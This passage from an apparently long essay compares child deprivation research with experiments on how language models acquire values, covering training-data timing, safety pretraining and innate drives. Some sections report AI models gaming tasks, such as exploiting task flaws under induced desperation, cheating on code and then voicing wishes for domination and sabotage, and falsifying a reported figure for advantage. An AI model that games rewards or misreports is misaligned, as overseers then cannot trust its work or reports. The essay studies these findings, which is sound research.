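where q is the strength of each earlier layer in that pathway, D is the number of layers and τ sets the time scale. The bracket is the error that remains. If the researchers blocked pathway b early on, pathway a learned the feature by itself and K(a) reached S. The bracket was then zero, and when they unblocked b it had nothing left to learn from. Blocking it late changed nothing, because both pathways had already learned their share. Deeper networks were more vulnerable.

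In one variation, they blocked pathway b for the first 200 epochs and permanently removed pathway a's ability to represent one feature. Pathway b then learned that feature and no others. In a classic experiment on kittens, the deprived eye similarly recovered only where the other eye was damaged.

In this experiment the network as a whole still gave correct answers, and only the division of labour was abnormal. But Kleinman and colleagues also found that first training a network on one table could make it worse at filling in the missing entries of another. This happened when what the network had already learned fit the second table's visible entries well enough to leave little error for training to correct, even though it predicted the missing entries poorly.

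A language model could in principle have the same trouble with late moral text. It might have learned a crude rule that people get angry with whoever caused a bad outcome. That rule predicts a lot of moral text correctly and fails mainly on accidents and failed attempts. If such cases were rare in the late data, training would do little to correct the rule. Nobody has tested this, and a large corpus contains so many excuses and apologies that the rule would probably cause substantial errors, which training could then correct.

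### A second language for a language model

The closest test on language models concerns language learning rather than values. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, trained small models, with 125 and 137 million parameters, on English and either German or Finnish. Some models trained on a mix of the two languages from the start. Others trained on one language for six epochs and then on the other for six, with 600 million tokens per language.

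People usually learn a second language better if they start young, but the models that began English late did as well as those that had it from the start, or slightly better. Starting late still did no harm when each stage was extended to 48 epochs to give the first language more time to become established.

The models also lost almost all of their first language once training on it stopped, however long that training had lasted. Continuing to mix it in during the second stage prevented the loss. Adults who emigrate rarely lose their first language completely, though children can. Constantinescu and colleagues mention Korean children adopted in France who later showed no recognition of Korean, some after as many as eight years in Korea.

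To get a human pattern, the researchers had to build it in. When the second language began, they added a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most for the first:

total loss = loss on the second language + λ × penalty.

The model learned English well but forgot German when λ was zero, and it kept its German but hardly learned English when λ was high. At intermediate values it kept some German and learned some English, which is roughly the position of an adult learner.

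These results refute the claim that any successful learner must develop a critical period just by learning. As Constantinescu and colleagues say, they are only weak evidence that the human critical period is innate. Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that older simulations found entrenchment because their networks were tiny, while modern models have spare capacity. The type of early experience may matter too. German has as much structure as English, so a model trained first on German resembles a classifier trained first on upside-down pictures, and those classifiers also recovered.

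The experiment does not test a late first language, the case closest to deprivation. Deaf people who first meet any language late in childhood provide strong evidence of a human critical period, but Constantinescu and colleagues considered an equivalent test outside the scope of their work because it would require training on something other than language. In a fairly close condition, they trained a model on Java, a programming language, before English, and it did better on a test of English grammar than most models that had started with a natural language. However, Java code contains many English words, and the differences between languages on that test may have been noise.

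### When safety data enters pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how the timing of such interventions affects a model's conduct. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using only text that a filter had classified as safe until the additions began. They added two kinds of material based on harmful text: passages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In one version of the experiment, they also inserted a marker into harmful passages. The additions began at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never.

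The researchers then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. They generated responses both by standard sampling from the ten most probable next tokens and with a method called SafeBeam. SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and repeatedly discards those after which the model assigns the harm marker a high probability.

| Test | Best starting point, standard sampling | Best starting point, SafeBeam |
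|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on harmless maths problems | 0% or 20% | 0% |
| Prompts optimised to break the model | little difference | 20% or 60% |

Under standard sampling, the base model trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that a model trained without abusive text is harder to correct. Starting late did not improve general ability either. Average scores on ordinary benchmarks were 37.2% for the earliest start and 35.6% for the 60% start.

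It makes sense that SafeBeam works better with an early start, because it relies on the model having learned exactly what the marker goes with, and starting early gives the model more practice. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity could also separate safe from harmful text more cleanly when the additions began early. A model can therefore represent the distinction better and still behave worse under standard sampling.

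Sam and colleagues suggest that a model first needs a general grasp of language and the world, and that safety lessons given too early may produce only shallow rules. But their design, like the orphanage studies, doesn't separate timing from amount. All the additions continued to the end of training, so a later start also meant fewer of them. The model whose additions started at 0% of training received 600 billion tokens of the modified mixture, and the one whose additions started at 60% received 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount, so timing must matter as well. That doesn't follow if a moderate amount is best, as it seemed to be for the forum posts in Li and colleagues' steering experiments. To isolate the effect of timing, they would need to hold the number of additions constant and vary only when they appear in training.

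### Late lessons and how long they last

Tice and colleagues tested even later exposure. They included examples of well-behaved AI systems throughout one model's training, only in midtraining (the last 9% of base-model training) for a second model, and only in a short extra stage afterwards (the final 1%) for a third. The two late versions used about 500 million tokens of examples, a tenth of what the first model used.

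Before post-training, late examples had the larger effect, whether they showed good or bad behaviour, which looks like a recency effect. After identical post-training, the model with good examples throughout training chose the bad action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model with good examples only in the final 1%. The training runs were not repeated, so this two-point gap could easily be chance. A tenth of the data, placed at the end, did nearly as well as the full amount spread over training.

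This is hard to reconcile with a window that closes early in pretraining, at least for behaviour on a two-option test. But Tice and colleagues cite work by Ji and others in which language models resisted further training and drifted back towards tendencies from pretraining. The effect appeared to grow with model size and the amount of data, so larger models may be harder to change late than the ones Tice and colleagues trained.

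What a model learns late in training can also fade. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, started with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model midtrained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. They trained one copy on 5,000 examples of helpful answers to everyday requests and another on 5,000 examples of programming. Another model then scored both copies' answers to 30 English questions in which animals' interests were at stake, such as how a farmer should deal with wild horses on his land.

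The midtrained model scored 60.2%. After the programming examples it scored 65.2%, not a significant change, but after the helpfulness examples it scored only 35.7%. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and receives a grade for each, lowered the score more with fewer examples. The score fell to 30.3% after 1,500 programming tasks and to 15.4% after 1,500 general requests.

Seawell and colleagues think helpfulness training interferes because it draws on the same internal representations as moral questions. But the helpfulness examples may simply have been poor. The dataset for the first comparison contains errors and badly written answers, and the model trained on it also fell from 56% to 22% on control questions. The reinforcement learning comparison used another dataset, but also a different scoring model for each subject. Without training on a third subject, such as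 maths, nobody can tell whether programming is unusually harmless or helpfulness data unusually harmful.

Seawell and colleagues had no model that learned compassion from the beginning of pretraining, so they can't tell whether the compassion faded because it came too late. They also used only 3,000 documents, a tiny amount compared with Tice and colleagues' 500 million tokens. Constantinescu and colleagues' models forgot their first language even after many epochs of training on it, but retained it when exposure continued. Developers could try the same with values by keeping some moral material in every later stage of training, a remedy that Seawell and colleagues list but have not tested.

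### How early values have to come

Models have no sensitive periods caused by maturation. The closest thing they have to a biological clock is the learning rate schedule, and developers can raise the rate again after it falls, as Tice and colleagues did for midtraining. Biologists are only beginning to learn how to lift the molecular brakes that close critical periods in animals.

It is too strong as a claim about entrenchment, because image classifiers and even linear networks can learn something early that permanently limits them. It is unknown whether the values a large language model learns early can limit it in the same way. The models that learned good conduct late had all been trained on text about people from the beginning. Tice and colleagues' late versions had ordinary unfiltered text throughout pretraining, and Sam and colleagues' safe-only text excluded harmful material but still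 covered kindness, promises and blame. As with the models that learned English after German, the later training built on something similar they had already learned.

These experiments therefore undermine the idea that explicit lessons about good conduct must be in the corpus from the first token. They don't test a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens before any moral text appears. Testing that would require two models trained on the same total amount of moral text, one with the text spread evenly through pretraining and the other with all of it in the last 40%, followed by identical post-training. If the second model still judged accidents too harshly after extra training on them, entrenchment would be the likely reason. If it came to judge them as the first model does, the delay would have been only an order effect.

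## Innate drives and what takes their place in a model

The last common reply is that a child is born with drives and a language model isn't. How much this matters depends on how much of people's concern for others comes from those drives rather than from upbringing.

### Byrnes's account of social drives

Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part, which includes the cortex, produces little of use at first and gradually builds a model of the world. The steering part, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and sends the rewards and other signals that train the learning part. The magazine Asterisk illustrates the theory with squirrels and people, whose learning parts have much the same structure. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other because their steering parts reward different things.

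In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes feels sure that the desire to be liked or admired is an innate drive. His evidence is that very young children crave admiration even when it gains them nothing, that the desire varies a lot in strength between people, and that some psychopaths seem to lack it. These are everyday observations, not experiments. Animal research gives firmer support for a related drive to seek company. Asterisk describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that produces an unpleasant state resembling loneliness when a mouse is isolated. A mouse in that state seeks company and socialises more than usual when it finds some.

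A drive like this needs experience to work. Suppose an acquaintance makes a remark about politics that implies you are stupid, and it hurts. You had to learn who she is and what her words imply, so your genes can't have specified in advance which thought should hurt. Byrnes suggests that the brain learns to connect such thoughts with hurt, with help from cruder built-in detectors. In his account of imprinting, a detector in a gosling's visual system responds to anything roughly mother-like between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and another circuit learns what that thing looks like. The gosling then follows it, even if it is a boot. He considers the mechanism plausible but says he hasn't read enough of the research to know whether it is correct.

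Byrnes concludes that suitable social instincts plus suitable life experience would give a brain-like AI system prosocial goals, but that experience alone would not. He points out that people occasionally raise a wolf or a chimpanzee from birth in a human family, with love and firm boundaries, and that these stories often end in serious injury.

The rock example proves little, because a rock can't learn anything. A chimpanzee raised in a human household learns a great deal but doesn't acquire human values. However, it has social drives that evolved for living among chimpanzees. If the stories about these chimpanzees are typical, they show that a good upbringing can fail when the learner has the wrong drives, but they leave open what would happen to a capable learner with no social drives.

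### Why kindness works on children

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made a more general argument in *Detached Lever Fallacy*. The title comes from a television plot in which a captain takes a control lever from an alien ship back to his own, which can then dematerialise too. Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to raise an AI system in a loving family make the captain's mistake of taking the lever without the machinery it controls. Upbringing works on a child only because of machinery that she already has.

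Some animals grow a thicker coat in cold weather. Such an animal needs more built-in machinery than one whose coat is always thick, because it also has to sense the cold and grow more fur in response. Yudkowsky believes that children have similar machinery for returning kindness with kindness. An AI system that wanted only to make paperclips would still want only that after being raised by loving parents. He adds that a designer who doesn't know how to build a system that is nice in all circumstances certainly can't build one that becomes nice in response to good parents.

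Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander. By Yudkowsky's rough estimate, only about 7.5 megabytes of the human genome specify how the brain wires itself, so social instincts had to evolve through small changes to parts that already existed. People could already predict others by imagining being them. It took only a small addition for them to feel some of what they imagined, wincing, for example, when someone else drops a rock on his foot. He says this kind of inheritance is why children in fairly bad situations can still develop empathy, though he admits he had only heard that they do.

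Alexander suggested that ordinary learning might play a larger role. When a five-year-old steals a biscuit and his parents punish him, he could learn never to steal, or only not to steal when he'll get caught. Because he is bad at judging when he'll get caught, following the second rule keeps getting him punished, so he settles on the first and never reconsiders it. Yudkowsky replied that people are better at detecting cheats than at solving logically identical puzzles about other things, which suggests that we have innate mechanisms for social life. But noticing that someone else has cheated is different from being unwilling to cheat yourself, so this reply doesn't refute Alexander's explanation. His explanation offers AI developers little reassurance, though, because it relies on the child being a poor judge of when his parents will find out. A learner that judged this well from the start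 would have no reason to prefer the rule of never stealing.

### Seeing that someone is hungry

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated a learner that has information about another's needs but no built-in concern for them. In their simplest set-up, two agents each have an energy level that is either high or low. At each step a high level has a 10% chance of becoming low, and it then stays low until the agent gets food. Only one of the agents can reach the food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. It learns from a reward

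r = β × (D before − D after),

where β is a constant and D, the "drive", measures how far the agent is from the state it should be in.

The researchers compared four versions of this agent. In the basic version, D depended only on the agent's own energy. A second version could also see its partner's energy level. A third couldn't see it, but its partner's condition counted towards its own drive:

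D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner).

The fourth version had both the information and the shared drive.

The basic agent rarely passed food, and seeing its partner's energy level made little difference. The agent with the shared drive passed food often, but without being able to see its partner's energy level. When it could see that level, it passed food mainly when its partner's energy was low.

The selfish result was inevitable in this set-up because passing food never improves the agent's own energy, as Yoshida and Man point out before running the simulation. A later version is more informative because even a selfish agent had some reason to keep its partner in good condition. Both agents could move around and find food, but each had a small chance of an accident that left it immobile until the other fed it. Helping still emerged only with the shared drive.

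These agents learned only from reward. Knowing that someone is hungry lets such a learner help more accurately but gives it no reason to help.

### What the orphanage studies hold constant

If values depend on both drives and experience, the Romanian studies varied only one of the two.

| | Plenty of social experience | Little social experience |
|---|---|---|
| Human social drives | A child in a family | A child in an orphanage |
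| No social drives at the start | A model trained on ordinary text | A model trained without social text |

Deprivation studies compare the two cases in the top row. They show what happens when human drives lack their usual input, but they can't show what that input does for a learner without those drives.

The closest human evidence about the bottom row would come from people born with unusually weak social drives who grew up in good homes. Some callous people seem to have inherited a weak emotional response. In the comments on *Nature &lt; Nurture for AIs*, Byrnes says that twin and adoption studies show antisocial personality disorder to be substantially predictable from genes and, leaving aside flagrant abuse and neglect, almost independent of parenting. If so, a loving home does little to make up for a weak drive. But the people in those studies had most of the ordinary human drives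 and differed in their strength, so the studies are weak evidence about a learner that starts with none.

### Viteri's case for nurture

Scott Viteri wrote that post to argue the opposite, that nurture matters more than nature once an AI system is capable enough. His main reason is that effective minds may resemble one another. For example, image classifiers that are accurate enough tend to form the same internal features, such as curve detectors. Since values are made of concepts, he expects the pressures that make concepts converge to act on values too.

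He imagines octopuses that have invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. They would have needed computers, chip factories and worldwide trade first. Because all of this requires cooperation on an enormous scale, he expects them to have reasonably human values. He doesn't conclude that AI is safe, because he thinks a system could become powerful enough to kill people long before the need to cooperate had made it wise. He also concedes that a civilisation devoted to paperclips might be very good at cooperating, and leaves that problem for a later post.

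Byrnes replied that an environment isn't training data until something turns what happens there into a loss or a reward. He described a program that wanders around a family's house until it finds a chess set, then plays against itself for ten years and learns only chess, however loving the family is.

Viteri said he had in mind systems that learn by predicting what they observe. Byrnes answered that a system trained to predict video of a household would learn to say "I'm hungry" when people typically say it, whereas a child says it when she is hungry herself. If the system's designers gave it an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal because it doesn't help predict the video.

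By the end, Viteri agreed that a programmer has to build something in, though he thinks a little is enough. He now claimed only that nurture matters more above some level of competence, and nobody has identified that level. Byrnes doubted that competence helps, since some very capable people are cruel.

Part of this disagreement is about words. Viteri counts the training procedure as nurture, while Byrnes treats the reward function as the counterpart of innate drives. A developer who chooses a reward is therefore working on nurture by Viteri's definition and on nature by Byrnes's. Both writers accept that the data alone doesn't determine what a learner will do with it.

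### Prediction and reward in place of drives

In a language model, the prediction objective turns text into behaviour. Pretraining adjusts the parameters to reduce

loss = −average of log p(next token | preceding text).

Training a model on a document where the next word is "sorry" makes it slightly more likely to produce "sorry" in similar circumstances. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and says nothing like it happens in a brain. Hearing someone apologise doesn't send commands to your own mouth. People do copy one another, but only when they want to, whereas a pretrained model needs no such motive. For example, a boy is more likely to take up skateboarding if someone he admires does it, and less likely if someone he despises does.

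The wolf and the rock are poor guides to language models, because a model can reproduce behaviour that came from other people's drives without having started with any of its own. Byrnes describes watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer with no social drives learns that queueing is a way to get ice cream, but feels no obligation to queue. A language model trained on stories about queues will tend to describe or choose queueing anyway, because the people in the stories did. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes predicts that future systems driven by reward will be ruthless by default, but he exempts today's models because the people they imitate aren't ruthless by default.

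Post-training adds rewards, but Byrnes thinks it mostly selects among behaviours that pretraining has already made available. To illustrate, he guesses that a model's chance of correctly answering a difficult mathematical problem is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on people's or other models' preferences, and 30% after training that rewards verified answers. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the rise. That scale can mislead when applied to conduct. A pharmacy model that concealed 30% of its errors would be much less safe to rely on than one that concealed 0.1%, even if pretraining had made both possible.

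Rewards are more like drives than prediction is, because they push a model towards an outcome whether or not people would have pursued it the same way. Byrnes expects them to erode the kindness that models have learned by imitation. When people in ordinary text are nice, they usually stay nice after the situation changes, so a model trained on that text mostly does too. Training on approval can't distinguish this niceness from pretence, since a rater sees the same answer either way. But a reward for succeeding at a task by any means favours lying whenever lying works. Byrnes bases this expectation partly on users' reports that models trained with such rewards lie and cheat more than earlier ones. He acknowledges that some of the cheating came from faulty training tasks, which developers can fix.

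### Whether imitated concern counts as motivation

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more skeptical of imitation. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk.

Someone who imitates a drunk isn't drunk, because drunkenness requires alcohol. But if the imitator were driving a car, the car would still swerve. Moral motivation in a model consists in how the model behaves. If a model keeping a pharmacy's stock records continued to log its own mistakes when this lowered its score and nobody was checking, it would have moral motivation, even if it had learned to do this by imitating honest pharmacists.

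The drunk example still raises the worry that imitated honesty might last only while the situation resembles those in which people in the training text were honest. An experimenter could test this by giving the model a stock log in which a predecessor has plainly been hiding errors. A pure imitator should treat the old entries as evidence of what kind of log it is continuing, and hide its own errors too. A model with a more robust concern for accuracy should report its mistake and perhaps flag the earlier ones. People also go along with bad practices at work, so a single lapse would prove little. A better measure would be how much the model's conduct changed when only the predecessor's entries changed.

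A second test would reward the model for hiding errors and count the rewarded rounds before the model stops reporting errors honestly. Asking the model what it thinks of honesty would not help with either test, because a model could give a perfect answer and still hide its errors.

### When nothing pushes a learner to fill the gap

Many of the neglected children in Romania still approached other people, some too readily. Nicaragua's homesigners invented gestures, and the deaf pupils in Managua created a full sign language. Byrnes cites this against Viteri because those children had seen no grammatical language they could have learned to predict. In each case, the children had a drive to make contact before they had the experience that normally satisfies it, and the drive led them to look for a substitute.

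Text prediction has no equivalent of an innate drive. The loss is an average over the tokens in the corpus, so if nobody in the corpus ever apologises, learning how to apologise doesn't lower it. The model also can't look for apologies elsewhere, because its developers choose its training data. The model trained without medical text filled the gap with whatever seemed likely.

Viteri suggests two ways around this. Developers might be able to ask a capable enough model what text to train it on next. Models that had seen no language might also invent one if they first learned to solve numerical problems and could then send each other messages. Neither he nor Byrnes tested the idea, and a designer would still have to supply the tasks that made communication useful.

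A child's drive for company can make deprivation milder, because a neglected child seeks what contact she can get from the child in the next cot or a nurse who stops for a moment. It can also make deprivation worse, because isolation is unpleasant only for a creature that wants company, and some of the stress of an orphanage probably comes from this unmet want. A model in pretraining has no need for the missing text and no way to compensate for it, so its failures should follow the gap in the data more closely than a child's do. For example, overfriendliness towards strangers makes sense in a child who wants company and hasn't learned whom to trust, but there is no reason to expect it in a model that merely lacks text about people.

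### Drives that come from training

A model that starts without drives may still acquire something like them. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. In their view, this character has a psychology of its own. For instance, AI assistants often appear frustrated when they struggle with a task, although nobody explicitly trained them to.

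When researchers trained Claude, Anthropic's model, to cheat on programming tasks, it also began to express a desire for world domination and impulses towards sabotage. Anthropic's persona selection theory suggests that cheating implied a malicious character, whose other traits then appeared too. If that is right, rewarding a narrow behavior can produce apparent wants that the developers never rewarded.

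More direct evidence comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *The method actors*, an essay about the paper, when the researchers strengthened the representation of desperation, the model exploited flaws in its tasks far more often. When they weakened it and added calm, the model accepted failure instead. The representation changed how the model did its work, not only how it talked about desperation, so it acts on the model's choices much as a drive would.

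The same technique could help with the pharmacy model. Suppose that weakening its representation of harm to patients made the model stop logging errors, but it still answered questions about professional ethics correctly. That representation would then be functioning as a motive.

These states have a different origin from a baby's drives. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests that models may develop these states because training pushes them to act like a character with human-like traits. A baby doesn't need to have seen lonely people to be distressed at being alone, so that distress persists in an orphanage. But a model's version of desperation probably depends on text about desperate people, so removing social text could take away much of the model's apparent motivation along with its social knowledge.

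Rewards could still produce drive-like behaviour in such a model, but a reward for working code does not depend on concern for anyone. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, one reader argues that a model built on imitation might keep human-like goals and something like human social instincts, even as reward makes it better at pursuing those goals. Byrnes answers that if models kept learning long enough, they would have to keep whatever new ideas worked, and the influence of the original text would fade. Both are predictions about systems that nobody had built. The dependence on text is easier to check. Researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on text without descriptions of people's feelings, reward both for the same programming tasks, and see whether the second model still develops a state that makes it cut corners when it is failing.

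## When a finding about children carries over to models

Models and children differ in many more ways than damage, timing and drives, but most of the differences don't affect a given inference. Warstadt and Bowman offer a rule for finding the ones that do, although they wrote it for drawing conclusions about children from models.

### The rule

In Warstadt and Bowman's toy experiment, a model trains without sentences like "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives", and then has to identify "live" as wrong at the end. They assume for the example that children have grounding, meaning that they can connect words to what they see and do, and that children have no inborn tendency to analyse sentences as phrases inside phrases.

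Suppose the model notices the error. If it has no such tendency either, a child should be able to notice the error too, because a child has grounding that the model lacks. But if the model's designers built the tendency in, its success may depend on that, so we can't infer anything about children from it.

If the model misses the error, it may have needed the missing sentences, or it might have managed without them if it had grounding. To conclude that children need those sentences, the experimenter would have to give the model everything else a child has.

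In general, a success carries over from one learner to another if the other has at least the same advantages. A failure carries over if the learner that failed had at least the advantages of the other. If A(x) is the set of advantages that learner x has, apart from the one under test, then a result for x holds for y when

success: A(x) ⊆ A(y)

failure: A(x) ⊇ A(y).

The rule assumes that an advantage never does harm, as Warstadt and Bowman do when they suppose that grounding can only help. An inference that breaks the rule can still have a true conclusion, but that conclusion needs other support.

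Research on grammar shows how hard the conditions are to meet. In BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best of these models scored 86% on a standard grammar test, where people score roughly 90%. Models at this scale hardly beat chance at forming complex questions. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the results neither prove nor disprove that grammar can be learned without inborn knowledge of language. Even a success would be hard to interpret, because some models go through the same text ten times, while a child hears a conversation once.

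### Turning the rule round

A finding about children carries over to models if it would still hold with a model in the child's place. If a neglected child failed to learn something despite having every advantage the model has and no additional handicap, we can expect the model to fail too. An ordinary child's success carries over if the child had no advantage that the model lacks.

Models' biggest advantage over children is the amount of language they receive. Warstadt and Bowman compared 100 million words for a ten-year-old, which is an uncertain figure, with 200 billion for GPT-3, which is now out of date. DeepSeek (2026) trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. Even at one and a half tokens per word, that is 22 trillion words, or 220,000 times the child's total, compared with 2,000 times for GPT-3.

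The child's figure is probably too high for a ten-year-old. Warstadt and Bowman cite newer estimates of 2 to 7 million words a year, which would give 20 to 70 million by age ten. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives 100 million for a thirteen-year-old. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites 350 million by college age, but warns that counts for people and models may not be comparable, because people encounter words in a rich setting and models get only text.

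The table extends Warstadt and Bowman's own list of advantages with drives, repetition and damage.

| | Child | Language model | Better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives | Wants company from birth | None at the start of pretraining | Child |
| Body and senses | Sees, touches and acts | Usually text only | Child |
| Interaction | People answer, comfort and correct her | Predicts finished documents | Child |
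| Amount of language | Up to 100 million words by age ten | 33 trillion tokens (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | Model |
| Kind of language | Mostly speech, with tone of voice | Mostly edited writing, with punctuation | Each in part |
| Repetition | Hears a conversation once | Can train on a text many times | Model |
| Working memory | A few items | Up to a million tokens (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | Model |
| Damage from deprivation | Possible hunger, stress and slower learning | None known from missing text alone | Model |

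Neither condition holds. The neglected child's failure doesn't carry over to the model because she lacks its enormous quantity of text and may also have suffered damage. Nor does the success of a child in a loving family, who has drives, a body and people who answer her, all of which the model lacks. The assumption that advantages never do harm is also doubtful here, since a drive for company is partly why isolation is so stressful.

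The studies of children are therefore not enough on their own to support any of the five conclusions about models. Other evidence better supports some of these conclusions, at least in a weaker form.

### Is social data necessary?

Written out, the argument is:

1. Children who grow up without social experience don't acquire human values. (Not shown.)
2. A model without social data has nothing that could make up for the lack. (False.)
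3. So a model without social data can't acquire human values.

The Romanian children always had some company, and the boys in Cali condemned deliberate harm as much as other boys did. But the argument from child deprivation to AI training would fail even if neglected children had no values, because a model can learn a lot about a subject from text on other subjects.

In *Artificial Neural Networks as Models of Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt (2022) tested this on a rule of English grammar. To turn "The string quartet he is rehearsing was composed by Mozart" into a question, a speaker moves "was" to the front and leaves "is" in place. A learner who had seen only simple questions might suppose that the first auxiliary verb always moves, which would produce "Is the string quartet he rehearsing was composed by Mozart?" Warstadt used an automatic parser to delete the sentences that show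 which verb moves, and trained models on the rest. Including the deleted sentences often helped models learn the rule, but was not always necessary.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, ran a similar experiment on models that predict the next move in a chess game as a language model predicts the next word. They trained some only on games in which nobody gives check. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies 65 to 68% of the time, compared with 68 to 71% for models trained on ordinary games. However, they often failed to treat the check as something they had to answer. The smallest of them had learned a lot about which reply was best, but when a knight gave check, it put only 57% of its probability on legal moves.

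An argument about information supports the conclusion better than the orphanage evidence does. Whether people in a given town think it rude to arrive early for dinner is a fact about those people. A network with random parameters doesn't contain that fact, so training has to provide it.

That argument is sound, and it supports the claim that something in a model's training must carry information about what people value. It doesn't follow that the model needs explicitly moral text, or that removing such text would remove the information.

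### Is it sufficient?

1. A child with plenty of social experience acquires human values.
2. Social text gives a model everything that social experience gives a child. (False.)
3. So a model with enough social text will acquire human values.

A model gets no comfort, responses or drives from text. The best reply is that it doesn't need any of these, because predicting text turns other people's conduct directly into the model's own behaviour.

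Good evidence supports this reply for moral knowledge. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found moral structure in every model it examined right after pretraining.

Findings about children's motivation do not carry over to models. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave models 248 scenarios in which doing wrong brings some advantage. In one, Dana works in a hospital office and is reporting the average emergency room wait. The wait was 38 minutes, but a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, requires it to be under 30. When asked which option Dana should choose, the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 consistently picked the honest figure. When told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. Across the scenarios that passed the study's screening, it acted against its own judgement about one time in five.

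Meta's assistant version of Llama 3.1 showed the same kind of gap. Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 built from the same pretrained weights, had no detectable gap, so the difference must come from post-training.

The models could reason before judging but had to act by giving a single letter, which weakens the comparison between judgement and action. When they reasoned about the stakes before acting, their choices came closer to their judgements. But the difference in format can't explain the whole gap, because OLMo-3 went against its judgement less often in matched scenarios that had the same difference but lacked the temptation.

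Post-training uses data too, so Tulu 3 may simply have had better examples. If so, the choice of examples and rewards after pretraining is part of the explanation, which contradicts the idea that a model needs only enough social text. Ordinary text, with the usual training, therefore seems to be enough for a good deal of moral knowledge, but pretraining alone doesn't determine whether a model will act on it.

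### Does it have to come early?

1. Children who receive normal care late often don't catch up completely.
2. Whatever holds them back also holds back models. (Unsupported.)
3. So social data must be in the corpus from the start.

Maturation can't limit a model's learning, and missing text isn't known to damage a model. The remaining explanation is entrenchment, which does occur in image classifiers, so anyone defending the conclusion should rely on it.

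Marosi and Antal's experiments are the closest test of how language models learn something late that was withheld from the start. They let seven-billion-parameter models read the names of capital cities but did not train them to predict those names. At six points in pretraining, they switched this training on and measured how much text a model then needed to reach a fixed score, as a percentage of what a new model needs. The later this training began, the less text the models needed. Starting from the last three points, one model needed 15%, 11% and 1.8%, and a second needed 22%, 12% and 1.1%. Starting from the three earlier points, neither model reached the score before the test ended.

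The same happened when a model missed most of the text on a whole subject. After training with only 3% of the usual text about the programming language Rust, the model wrote Rust programs that compiled 18% of the time, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. After further training with the missing text restored, equal to 13% of the model's total training, the rates were 37% for the filtered model and 41% for the unfiltered one.

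Capitals and programming aren't values, and a model that has never learned the capital of Peru has no false belief to overcome. The chess experiments are more relevant to the worry about entrenched habits. About 7% of positions involve a check, so a habit of ignoring checks works well almost all the time. One model had acquired this habit because it never trained on predicting replies to check. When Marosi and Antal added those replies to its training, it began to drop the habit within the first 1% of the text a new model would have needed. But every added example contradicted the habit, and such examples may be rarer in moral text.

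The timing of moral text in training may affect a model's values, but there is no evidence that the text must come before a certain point. A developer who adds it late should expect to need some extra to make up for the delay, though perhaps not much.

### Would a model fail as deprived children do?

1. Deprived children have their characteristic problems because they lack social information. (Mostly false.)
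2. A model without social text lacks the same information.
3. So the model will have recognisably similar problems.

Overfriendliness depends on wanting company, and trouble with attention may come from stress or impaired learning. Changing the input can also affect children and models differently. Bazin and colleagues report evidence that speech addressed directly to children helps them learn English, while speech they overhear helps little. But varying the share of child-directed speech in a model's training text had no consistent effect on its grammar.

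It would be more reasonable to predict only the problems that seem to come from missing information, such as the trouble late-signing deaf children have with false beliefs. We would then expect a model trained on little text about mistakes and excuses to judge people by outcomes and ignore their intentions, much as the boys in Cali tended to.

The chess models suggest that a language model trained without moral text might condemn accidents too little. The chess model that never trained on replies to check put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal if there had been no check, against 2% for a fully trained model. Similarly, given a story in which a man breaks his friend's arm, the language model might continue as if nothing had happened and describe what they had for dinner. The evidence from children suggests instead that the model would condemn accidents too harshly,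 but gives no reason to prefer that prediction.

### Does the human case set the amount?

1. A child acquires human values from about 100 million words.
2. A model needs the same number of words, or some fixed multiple of it. (False.)
3. So that number or multiple is the right target for a model's social data.

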